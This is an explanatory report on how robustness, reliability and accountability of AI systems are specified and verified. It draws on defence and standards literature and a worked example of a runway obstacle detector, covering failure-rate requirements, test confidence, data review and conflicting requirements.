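# Justified confidence in AI systems: how robustness, reliability and accountability are specified and verified

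## What justified confidence means

Confidence in a system is justified when it is no stronger than the evidence and argument behind it. Engineers of aircraft controls, nuclear shutdown systems and medical devices have long had to justify confidence in their work before anyone could depend on it. Since about 2021, US defence bodies have set the same goal for artificial intelligence (AI), where it is harder to reach. Much of the effort goes into robustness, reliability and accountability. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or because an adversary changes them. Reliability is the probability that the system performs without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. Accountability means that named people must answer for what the system does, and that records let others check their answers.

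The term "justified confidence" comes from the vocabulary part of the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. It defines a claim narrowly, as a true-or-false statement about a property of the system, with limits on the property's value, on the conditions and period for which the statement holds, and on the uncertainty that remains.

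Suppose a camera system on an uncrewed cargo aircraft reports runway obstacles before landing. To qualify as a claim, "the runway detector is safe" must be made more specific. For example, the claim could be that the detector reports at least 97% of objects longer than 30 centimetres early enough for the aircraft to abort the landing, with at most a 5% risk that the tests have overstated that rate. (A real landing system would need a far higher detection rate.) The claim would apply in daylight, with at least five kilometres of visibility, and until the next software change. These conditions, which can also cover places, users and threats, make up the system's operating domain.

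Whether test results support the claim depends on their uncertainty as well as the estimated detection rate. Suppose testers put out 50 objects and the detector reports 49 of them, or 98%. In a larger campaign, they put out 5,000 objects and the detector reports 4,900, again 98%. The small campaign is compatible with true rates from about 89% to almost 100%, and the large one with rates from 97.6% to 98.4%. Only the large campaign supports the claim, even though both give the same estimate. ISO makes this point more generally, saying that work that only narrows the uncertainty can still be worthwhile because it gives decision-makers a better basis for their decisions.

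ISO requires stronger grounds for confidence when more depends on the system, and singles out complex systems, novel systems and technologies with a history of problems, giving software as an example. A runway detector that advises a remote pilot who is also watching the video needs weaker grounds than one that decides alone. However, ISO does not quantify how strong the grounds must be or explain how to measure or demonstrate any particular property.

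### From a standard to a policy goal

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and national security, adopted the phrase "justified confidence" in its final report of March 2021. The phrase appears in the title of the chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, and a footnote credits the 2019 edition of the ISO standard. The commission argued that if AI systems often fail to work as designed, or are unpredictable in harmful ways, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them, Congress will stop funding them, and the public will stop supporting them.

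NSCAI grouped its recommendations into five areas: robust and reliable AI; human-AI interaction and teaming; testing, evaluation, verification and validation; leadership; and accountability and governance. It left the people in charge of using AI to answer this question case by case: "In the given circumstance, how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?"

The adjective used with "confidence" has changed from "justified" to "sufficient" in some recent work. The 2024 slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), described a mission of giving stakeholders "justified confidence" in military AI. A year later, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of them from the same office, defined assurance in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) as grounds for "sufficient confidence" that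 an AI system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life.

Confidence is justified when it fits the evidence, and sufficient when it meets the needs of a decision. Testers may be justified in being 90% confident that the runway detector meets its claim, but that is probably much too weak to let the aircraft land unattended. A commander in a hurry may feel sure enough to fly without good grounds. Kapusta and colleagues keep the word "grounds", so that commander's confidence doesn't meet their definition. But the definition shifts attention to a threshold that stakeholders set, and stakeholders with a deadline can set it low.

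In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), Tate, an analyst at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have "sufficient justified confidence" in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. Assurance therefore depends on whose confidence matters, how much they require given the risks and benefits, and how much the available evidence justifies. Of the proposed definitions, this seems the most useful because it makes clear when the evidence justifies less confidence than the authorities require.

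A workshop for the US Army in September 2022 produced a broader reading. In the proceedings, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), co-chair Jennie Hwang describes justified confidence as a fusion of software, hardware, data, computing, communication and human integration, and also stresses assessing uncertainty and anticipating future developments. This works better as a list of places where grounds for confidence may be missing than as a definition, because it has little to do with belief or evidence. For example, a runway detector with excellent software can still fail an operator because a data link drops or a remote pilot misreads the display.

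### Confidence, trust and trustworthiness

People use "trust in AI" to mean several different things. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, report more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology in the academic literature, and over 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. They define trust as a state of mind in whoever relies on the system, and trustworthiness as a property of the system that varies with the goal, the environment and the level of risk.

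Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets two conditions. The first is that the system dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things when people use it correctly. The second is that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. The second condition excludes systems that work only with ideal users. Tate cites AI for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in clinical practice without improving detection.

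Confidence, like trust, is a belief, but it is specifically belief in a stated claim. Evidence can raise or lower it by degrees. A system may deserve confidence before anyone has grounds for it. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

Some users are not used to treating confidence as a matter of degree. According to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), air force crews start out trusting new aircraft because testers have earned that trust over 70 years, and they tend to see trust in hardware as a yes-or-no matter. AI has no such record. The report's committee expects users to gain confidence gradually, seeing a system perform well in low-risk tasks before they rely on it in high-risk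 ones. The committee also describes justified confidence as how well a system can justify its own decisions, which confuses it with explainability. A detector can have an excellent test record without explaining any of its outputs, and a system can give a plausible explanation for a bad decision.

A model's own confidence score differs from justified confidence. Image classifiers commonly attach a number between 0 and 1 to each answer, so the runway detector might output "clear runway, 0.98". The score comes from the same training as the answer and can be just as wrong. Conformal prediction, which Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania presented at the Army workshop, partly addresses this problem by replacing the single answer with a set of candidate labels. The method scores how badly each label fits the model's prediction. Using labelled examples kept out of training, it finds the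 cutoff below which 95% of the true labels' scores fall. For each new image, it keeps every label that scores below that cutoff.

The resulting sets contain the true label 95% of the time, but only on average and if the new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. As Roth pointed out in the National Academies proceedings, a group that makes up less than 5% of cases might have no coverage at all. If night landings are 4% of the total, sets that cover 99% of daytime images and no night images still reach 95% overall. An operator needs evidence about night landings from outside the model before trusting the detector's score at night.

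Researchers who study human-machine interaction usually compare trust with what the system can do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls trust calibrated when users' confidence tracks the system's actual capabilities and limitations. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a causal version, in which trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Assurance has to compare confidence with the evidence instead, since nobody can look up the true capability beforehand. Doubting a good system that nobody has tested is correct given the evidence, even though it counts as undertrust when measured against capability.

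| Evidence for the claim | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Justified: thousands of representative landings support the runway detector's claim, and the operator relies on it | Too low: the same evidence exists, but the operator leaves the detector off and pays for manual runway checks |
| Weak | Too high: after a dozen fair-weather demonstrations, the operator lets the aircraft land unattended in rain | Justified: after the same demonstrations, the operator allows only supervised landings while testing continues |

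*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), warns against both using systems too soon, while they are still unsafe, and using them too late and missing valuable opportunities.

Razin and Alexander describe a case in which confidence in a system exceeded the evidence for it, with fatal results. The US Army and its main contractor praised the Patriot missile defence system after the 1991 Gulf War, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Before the 2003 Iraq war, tests against aircraft consisted of a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. The war then involved tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features absent from the tests. Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado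 and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. Operators' over-reliance on the system was one of many contributing factors. Patriot's successes against missiles were good evidence that it could intercept them, but almost no evidence that it would avoid shooting down friendly aircraft.

Assurance specialists guard against this kind of slippage by separating claim, evidence and argument. The evidence is what people have observed of the system, and the argument explains why observations made under particular conditions support a claim about the system in use. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), claims without evidence give no basis for confidence, evidence without claims leads to unfocused testing, and without an argument the system appears assured although nobody has examined the inference. The last of these is roughly what happened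 with Patriot. An assurance case sets out all three parts so that others can audit them. Dstl wants the people compiling the case to look for evidence against the system too, and suspects that anyone who finds none has not looked hard enough.

### Verification, validation and the three attributes

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that both the system and its requirements meet the actual need when the system is in use. Dstl phrases these as the questions "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" Both use test and evaluation, which means collecting data on a system's behaviour and judging the data against stated criteria.

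A system can pass verification by meeting its requirements and still fail validation because those requirements are inadequate. Suppose a runway detector is required to report every object longer than 30 centimetres, and it does. If a storm washes a hole in the runway, the detector may correctly report no object, and the aircraft lands in the hole. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot because it depends on people having foreseen the hazards and described the environment properly. They rank the description of the environment among the most fault-prone parts of engineering.

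The three attributes need separate checks because a system can have any one of them alone. Picture three versions of the runway detector:

- The reliable version misses nothing in thousands of clear daytime landings, the only conditions for which its makers specified it. Light fog blinds it, it keeps no records, and no one has agreed to answer for it.
- The robust version recognizes obstacles as well in fog, or when someone has painted misleading patterns on the tarmac, as on a clear day. But its computer freezes about once in thirty landings whatever the weather, and again there are no records and no one responsible.
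- The accountable version stores every image and decision, and a named engineer and a named operations manager must explain each error. They have a great deal to explain, since it misses obstacles often, and more often in rain.

The boundary between robustness and reliability depends on the operating domain. Once the makers include fog in the stated conditions, failures in fog count against reliability too.

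Usage also varies between documents. NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a forerunner of the final report, defines a reliable system as one that performs as intended within its intended domain of use, without specifying a probability. The commissioners divided the failures that robustness must withstand into intentional ones, such as an attacker contaminating the training data, and unintentional ones, such as distribution shift, where the data a system meets in use differs from the data developers used to build or test it. For accountability, they wanted systems to be auditable, so that reviewers can establish whether a system complies with policy at each stage of its life, and traceable, so that staff can understand how others developed and operated it. The 2021 NSCAI chapter adds that agencies must be able to hold humans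 accountable, including for misuse.

### What machine learning upsets

In conventional engineering, requirements flow down from a concise statement of purpose to precise instructions for each part, and testers use that chain to connect low-level behaviour, which is easy to check, with what the system is for. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers must show that the specifications satisfy the requirements, that the implementation satisfies the specifications, and that anything extra in the implementation does no harm. All of this assumes a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work.

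Machine learning removes the middle of the chain. Engineers can still write the top requirement, to report every object longer than 30 centimetres. They can also read the bottom level exactly, since a trained neural network is a long list of numbers called weights. But nobody can write the rule in between, which would determine whether any possible array of pixels shows an obstacle. Instead, developers collect labelled images, and a training program adjusts millions or billions of weights until the outputs match the labels. Dstl calls the training data a partial expression of the requirements. The labels identify obstacles in the collected images but don't specify which other images count as similar.

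The range of possible inputs to an AI system can be enormous. A one-megapixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels can take 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> forms, a number about 2.4 million digits long. Kapusta and colleagues add that small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behaviour. A network with fixed weights will generally give the same answer to the same image, so the difficulty people sometimes attribute to randomness is instead the lack of a reason to expect the right answer on the next image.

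More testing is not enough to justify confidence in an AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody certifies airliners by testing alone, because the tolerable failure rates are far too low to observe in testing. Airliner tests add to the confidence engineers already have from understanding the design, but engineers have little such understanding of a learned component. Some systems also keep learning in the field, so earlier test results may no longer apply to them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that testers face a fundamental and persistent problem in knowing what requirements to test against.

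There is some disagreement about where confidence should come from. One approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour and call the dependability perspective, is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means. The other, the trustworthiness perspective, relies on evidence about the learned component itself. Guards work well for some hazards. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can abort a landing if the camera stops sending images. But a guard against missed obstacles has to detect obstacles itself, which usually takes more machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and expect real systems to combine the two approaches. A runway detector does little besides perception, so its developers have to specify what the learned component must do in terms a tester can check.

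## Writing the attributes into requirements

Testers can fail a system only if its requirements set a limit, and the words "robust, reliable and accountable" don't set one. Official definitions often don't either. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), an annex from the European Defence Agency, defines robustness as maintaining the intended level of performance "under any circumstances". No system can do that, so testers would have to fail every system or choose the circumstances themselves. The annex lists no metrics for several other properties, including autonomy. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that quantifiable metrics are not well established for the department's AI principles, which include "reliable" and "traceable". *Safe and Effective* (2025),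 a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the offices responsible for such principles work with engineers to turn them into parameters that testers can assess.

Engineers can turn a broad aim into a testable limit in seven steps. They state the mission need, describe the operating domain, look for hazards, and set a maximum acceptable rate for each hazard. They then assign the AI component a share of that rate, write the share as a measurable requirement, and plan the evidence that would show whether the component meets it.

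### From mission need to failure rate

Suppose an operator wants to fly cargo to small airfields where nobody is available to inspect the runway before a landing. The mission need is to land without hitting anything. The Department of Defense advises against mentioning AI in the statement of that need, because using AI is a design choice and there may be a better one.

The operating domain comes next, and published work on vision-based landing shows roughly how much detail it needs. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes a set of landing images, covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the landing threshold, within 3 degrees of the centreline and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. Its domain also includes the time of day and the weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests runway-finding software on images of this kind and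 adds the condition that the runway is fully visible. That condition would be wrong for a detector that looks for obstacles on the runway, because a parked truck hides part of the runway, so the most important case would fall outside the domain. The invented detector's domain is a list of named paved runways, in daylight, without rain, and with at least five kilometres of visibility.

Engineers then ask how the detector could contribute to an accident. An aircraft could land on an occupied runway because the detector misses an obstacle, its report arrives too late, or the aircraft fails to abort the landing. False reports are also a hazard, since an aircraft that aborts several times may run short of fuel. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines two established tools. In a hazard and operability study, engineers ask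 what could cause each of the system's properties to deviate from what they intended, and what would follow. They then draw a fault tree, which links each accident to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. They try different failure probabilities in the tree, looking for a practical set that keeps the risk of the accident tolerable.

For the runway detector, suppose the operator and the regulator accept at most one collision with an obstacle per million landings. Airfield records suggest that something is on the runway in one landing in 2,000. Of the landings with an obstacle, the share that may end in a collision is then:

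1/1,000,000 ÷ 1/2,000 = 1/500

The engineers give half of this allowance to the detector and keep the other half for the data link, the flight computer and the aborted landing itself. The detector's reliability requirement is therefore to miss an obstacle in at most 1 in 1,000 landings where one is present, shown with 95% confidence. The engineers plan to show this by testing the detector with obstacles on real runways, which will take about 3,000 landings if it misses nothing.

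This calculation depends heavily on the airfield records. If obstacles turn up in one landing in 200 instead of one in 2,000, a detector that only just meets its requirement will allow ten times as many collisions as planned. The one-in-2,000 figure should therefore appear beside the requirement as an assumption, and somebody has to keep checking it once flights begin.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the same method to a worked example from aviation, a camera system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilot should be looking out anyway, and aviation guidance allows one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier fault-tree analysis, which Pai adopts, allowed 4 failures per 10,000 flights from missed signs. An aircraft meets an average of two such signs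 per flight, so the machine-learning component may miss at most 2 in 10,000 signs.

Aircraft engineers don't normally give software a failure probability at all. As Pai explains, existing guidelines deliberately avoid the idea and demand a more rigorous development process when the effects of an error would be worse. For a trained network with fixed weights, which repeats its answers, it isn't obvious what a probability of failure would even refer to. Pai's answer is that the chance lies in which inputs turn up. Let Pr(x) be how often input x occurs in use, and let 1<sub>f</sub>(x) equal 1 if the model f answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. Then:

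Probability of failure = Σ 1<sub>f</sub>(x) · Pr(x), added up over all inputs x

A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and its operating domain. For example, a detector might miss every grey obstacle on grey concrete but detect everything else. It would just meet the requirement at an airfield where one obstacle in 1,000 is grey, but its miss rate would be 100 times as high at an airfield next to a quarry, where one in ten is grey.

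Developers usually report accuracy per image, but safety depends on the whole encounter with a sign or obstacle, so the requirement also has to count encounters. In Pai's example the aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the camera has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 of those metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking, which leaves the software a little over a second. It examines 12 images in that time and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. If misses were independent, a detector that missed an obstacle in 10% of images would miss it in three successive images only one time in 1,000. But successive images are nearly identical, and glare that hides an object in one will probably hide it in the next, so the runway requirement counts landings instead of images.

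The same gap exists in automated driving. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that safety requirements apply to the whole vehicle, while proposals for assuring perception software address only that component and lack the argument that should connect the two. They offer a template for that argument.

### The six-part scenario

Software architects have a standard form, the quality attribute scenario, for requirements about how well a system does something. Engineers call these requirements quality attributes or non-functional requirements. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) applies the form to machine learning. The table gives the six parts of a scenario for the runway detector.

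| Part | Reliability | Robustness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: where the stimulus comes from | Ground crews, wildlife, earlier aircraft | The same, plus weather, dirt or an adversary | An investigator from outside the project |
| Stimulus: what happens | An object longer than 30 cm lies on the runway during the approach | The same, with one listed change: light rain, low sun, dirt over 5% of the lens, or a misleading pattern on the object | The investigator asks for an explanation of one past landing, picked at random |
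| Artifact: what the stimulus acts on | The camera, the model and the code that combines its outputs | The same | The recorder and the operator's staff |
| Environment: the circumstances | Listed runways, daylight, no rain, visibility of at least 5 km | The same, apart from the listed change | Normal operations, up to 90 days after the landing |
| Response: what should follow | The detector reports the object in time to abort | The detector reports the object, or declares its view unusable, in time to abort | Staff establish what the detector reported and why, and who approved the flight |
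| Response measure: how to judge the response | It misses the object in at most 1 landing in 1,000, shown with 95% confidence | It does neither in at most 1 landing in 1,000 for each change, shown with 95% confidence | Staff give a complete answer within one working day in 20 drills out of 20 |

A scenario in this form converts directly into a test. The source and stimulus determine what test data to collect, the environment what conditions to reproduce, and the response and its measure what to record and when the system passes. Brower-Sinning and colleagues always treat the model as the artifact. That works for accuracy, but an accountability requirement must also cover people and records, because a model cannot be held accountable.

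Their method is part of a testing tool that several teams adopted in an organisation whose models kept failing during integration and operation. Developers and product owners there said it uncovered more relevant requirements and caught problems earlier. The paper gives no failure counts from before and after adoption, so the evidence is encouraging feedback from one organisation rather than a measured effect.

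Leaving out any part of a requirement causes problems, and leaving out the environment, the measure or the confidence level causes the most. If the requirement doesn't specify the environment, a supplier can pass by testing the runway detector at one airfield around noon in June. If the operator then flies in January, with the sun just above the horizon, and the detector misses a crate, the supplier and the operator can each argue that the requirement supports their position.

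The choice of measure matters just as much. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a step-by-step guide to arguing that a learned component is safe, gives the example requirement that a component identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Accuracy is a poor measure when the thing to detect is rare. If there is an obstacle on the runway in 1 landing out of 2,000, a detector that always reported a clear runway would be 99.95% accurate. Limiting misses alone doesn't work either, because a detector that reported an obstacle on every approach would never miss one. The guide warns against relying on a single measure, so the runway detector also needs a limit on false reports, such as at most 1 in 200 landings on a clear runway. Errors of the same type can also differ in their consequences. In the guide's example, reading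 a 40 mph speed sign as 30 is much less dangerous than reading it as 70.

If a requirement doesn't state a confidence level, the supplier decides how much testing is enough. A detector that misses an obstacle in 1 landing in 200, five times the limit, has a 37% chance of getting through 200 test landings without a miss. The supplier could then truthfully report a miss rate of zero.

A requirement that states a confidence level also needs to put the burden of proof on the supplier. In one scenario from Brower-Sinning and colleagues, a flower identification app should recognise blurred photographs "at rates equal to that of non-blurred images", according to a statistical test at the 5% level. If "equal" means that the test finds no significant difference, almost any model will pass with ten blurred photographs, because such a small sample rarely reveals a difference. The supplier can therefore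 make the requirement easier to pass by testing less. The runway requirement avoids this by making the supplier show that the miss rate is below the limit.

### Data as part of the specification

The scenarios set limits on the detector's mistakes, but they don't describe what an obstacle looks like. The training images do that, so this part of the specification is only implicit. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, ask what is then left to verify against. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests engineers could treat the data as detailed requirements. Somebody would then have to review the data as carefully as a written requirement.

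*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists four properties for such a review. Applied to the runway detector, they would be:

- **Relevance.** The images show runways from the height and angle of the cargo aircraft's own camera. The guide's example for a road vehicle excludes aerial views for the same reason.
- **Completeness.** They cover every listed runway surface and all the hours of daylight.
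- **Accuracy.** The labels are right, and labellers follow one rule for objects that are partly hidden. The guide cites a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled their disagreements about labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.
- **Balance.** The set contains enough examples of each kind of object.

Balance can conflict with realism. A realistic set of images from 100,000 landings would include only about 50 landings with an obstacle, far too few to learn from. The Department of Defense notes that data representing normal conditions are insufficient, and may even be counterproductive, where a system must work well on very rare events. Developers of the runway detector would therefore include obstacles in their data far more often than they occur, and testers would have to weight their results by the real frequencies to estimate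 the failure rate. Testers also need runways that the developers haven't used. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* splits its data by runway because images of one runway are so similar that a random split would leak training data into the validation set.

Data are still only a partial specification. The written requirement to report every object longer than 30 centimetres covers a crashed drone, whether or not anyone has photographed one on a runway. Reviewers need that requirement because they cannot tell from the images alone what is missing.

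The written requirements need validation too. AMLAS recommends having experts review them or simulating a component that meets them. For the runway detector, engineers could simulate millions of landings with a detector that misses exactly 1 obstacle in 1,000 and count the collisions.

### Human performance as the yardstick

Hazard analysis can set a failure rate, but it doesn't determine how much dirt, noise or glare a vision system should tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect human decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. They call this a reliability requirement, but this report classes it as robustness because it concerns changed inputs.

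The researchers defined a scale of visual change, from 0 for changes that people can't see (or that improve the image) to 1 for severe degradation. They then altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, contrast and random noise. About 2,000 people saw the images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. For each kind of alteration, the researchers found the point on the scale at which human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the original photographs. People tolerated frost up to 0.84 but random shifts in colour only up to 0.48. The first version of the requirement is that a model's accuracy on images altered up to that point must be no lower than on the originals. The second is that the model's answers must stay the same, which testers can check without knowing the right answers.

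ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed the requirement that random noise not reduce its accuracy. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so at 95% confidence the fall could have been as large as 1.45 points. The noise may not have harmed the model at all, since the estimated fall is smaller than its uncertainty, but passing required evidence that it hadn't. The model would have passed on the same data if the requirement had tolerated a fall of two points. Some tolerance seems sensible, because otherwise even a model unaffected by noise would usually fail.

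The British card *Measuring Reliability*, a discussion aid for defence project teams, says an AI system should perform at least as reliably as the people or traditional systems it replaces. The US Department of Defense is wary of such requirements. It asks whether "as well as humans" refers to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. It adds that human baselines vary a great deal on the tasks people give to AI.

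Hu and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity by fixing the task, the images and the viewing time, but this also limits where their numbers apply. On a second, lower-resolution collection of images, the tolerance for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Their requirement is also relative. In one of their illustrations, a model satisfies it by getting one image in three right both before and after the change.

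Comparing a system with humans therefore seems useful for choosing which changes it must tolerate, but much less useful for setting its failure rate. For the runway detector, that rate would depend on which human the engineers picked. A remote pilot watching compressed video might often miss a 30-centimetre object, while an inspector driving along the runway would almost never miss one.

### What practitioners do

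Few organisations seem to write requirements this carefully. For *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) interviewed ten practitioners and found few established ways to identify, scope or measure such requirements. Some of the practitioners didn't know the term "non-functional requirements".

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) analysed 188 complete survey responses from 25 countries, collected in early 2022. About 17% of those who answered the question said their projects didn't document requirements at all, and about 11% said their projects didn't consider non-functional requirements. Respondents most often named data quality as critical (70%), followed by model reliability (43%). Project leaders and data scientists handled most of the requirements work, and only two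 respondents called themselves requirements engineers. When asked what was most difficult, 67% chose managing customers' expectations and 57% chose aligning requirements with data.

The survey is good evidence that undocumented requirements are common, but weak evidence of exactly how common they are. The paper gives 95% intervals less than half a percentage point wide, but with about 170 answers to each question, sampling error alone is around six points either way for the 17% figure. The respondents were also volunteers, whom the researchers reached through partner companies and social media.

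*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) reports that validated techniques for these requirements are still lacking. For robustness, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) derived 43 general requirements for auditors and surveyed practitioners about them in July and August 2026.

### Designing a system so that evidence is obtainable

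A requirement is of little use if it is too expensive to test. The Department of Defense asks its testers to consider whether a requirement can be tested in practice and at an acceptable cost, as well as in principle. Engineers can partly address this problem by treating justified confidence as a design goal and choosing a system that they can gather evidence about, even if another would perform slightly better.

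The easiest measure is often to narrow the operating domain. Restricting the runway detector to twenty named runways in daylight removes night, snow and unfamiliar surfaces from the test plan. The restriction must be enforceable, so the aircraft needs a way to check that it is in daylight and approaching a listed runway.

Engineers can also separate the parts they can specify completely from the part that has to learn. A few lines of ordinary code can decide whether to abort the landing, given the detector's report, and testers can check every case. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, takes this separation much further for collision-avoidance systems, which tell pilots how to steer away from other aircraft. The correct advice for each situation comes from a huge table that won't fit on current flight computers,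 so earlier researchers trained small neural networks to imitate it, with occasional errors. The paper's method compares the network's answer with the table at every entry and stores the entries the network gets wrong in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the software would look in the small table first and use the network only if it finds nothing there.

In tests on two simplified open-source systems, the best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the small table corrected the rest. Together, a network and its small table took up almost a thousand times less space than the full table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times less for vertical ones. They give the right advice at every point in the full table, but that alone does not guarantee the right advice for situations between the points. The method needs a complete table of right answers, and none exists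 for photographs of runways, so safety nets can't replace statistical testing of the runway detector.

Engineers can also build checks into the interfaces between components. The runway detector could attach the time of the latest image to every report, and the flight computer could respond to a late, missing or garbled report as it would to an obstacle. Testers can then cut the cable or freeze the image and see whether the aircraft aborts. The companion card *Measuring Robustness* recommends fallbacks of this kind, such as switching to a predefined safe mode or passing the problem to a human operator.

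Extra components add to the testing work. A common design pairs a learned component with a simpler, safer one and adds a monitor that switches between them. The Department of Defense points out that testers must then examine the simple component, the monitor and all the connections, so developers may be choosing between two systems that are both hard to test.

Built-in instruments that record a system's internal workings make each test more informative. According to the Department of Defense, predicting how a system will behave in untested conditions depends on knowing whether it made its decisions for the right reasons. A runway detector that detected a crate by its shadow would pass a test at noon on a sunny day and fail under cloud, and only a record of its internal workings would reveal this beforehand. Buyers have to specify these instruments in the contract because the instruments cost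 money, add weight, and use space and power.

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) turns several of these ideas into a checklist for Pentagon programmes. The checklist includes, for example, whether the requirements cover activity logging, behaviour outside the model's safe bounds, and when to retrain. The answers change the test plan. Testers test hardware up to the limits the programme has defined, or until it fails if the programme hasn't defined any.

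### When requirements conflict

Improving one attribute often makes another worse. Most detectors report an object only when the signs of it are stronger than an adjustable threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false reports. At the permitted rate of 1 false report in 200 landings, the runway detector causes about ten needless aborted landings for every real obstacle. If the developers halved the misses but doubled the false reports, there would be about twenty needless aborted landings for every real obstacle, and remote pilots might start to override the warnings. Collisions could then become more likely, even though the detector missed fewer obstacles.

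The robustness requirement has a similar weakness. It allows "view unusable" as a safe response, so a detector that reports this in even the lightest rain would meet the requirement. If the operator needs to land in light rain, a further requirement has to limit how often the detector reports "view unusable".

Average and worst-case performance can also conflict. The Department of Defense warns that optimising a learned system's average behaviour may worsen its behaviour on unusual inputs, and that the relative importance of the two depends on the mission. Brower-Sinning and colleagues note that a model that is accurate across many operating conditions may need more computing power than a small device has, and that the people who commission the system may prefer one that the device can run. Writing both scenarios down early forces them to make that choice openly.

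The Department of Defense expects that, as testers learn more about a system, programmes will be able to trade a shortfall on one requirement against exceeding another, provided the mission still succeeds. That seems reasonable for speed or image quality, but it is riskier for a limit that came from a hazard analysis. A low false-alarm rate doesn't make a detector that misses 1 obstacle in 500 any safer. Engineers would have to return to the fault tree and find another way to reduce the risk, for instance by adding a radar.

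### Fixing requirements early

Many machine-learning developers object that requirements of this kind come too early. Nobody knows what miss rate is achievable until the team has trained several models, so a limit set earlier may be impossible to meet or needlessly lax. Freezing the limit would also discourage developers from acting on what they learn. This difficulty arises in aviation, where Christensen and colleagues describe a mismatch between iterative machine-learning development and standards that proceed through documents and formal gates.

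The usual reply is that limits can change as long as someone controls the changes. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, give this a precise form. They start from a standard relation in requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

The relation between domain assumptions D, specification S and requirements R holds if a system that behaves according to S satisfies R whenever D is true. A failure in testing shows that the relation doesn't hold, and developers can respond by changing any of the three. They can retrain the model or alter its thresholds (S), restate what the stakeholders need (R), or make the limits of the domain explicit (D). Then they test again.

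The researchers tried this on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They searched through combinations of pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather, and found failures with children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They took failures in extreme fog as a sign that the domain needed clearer limits.

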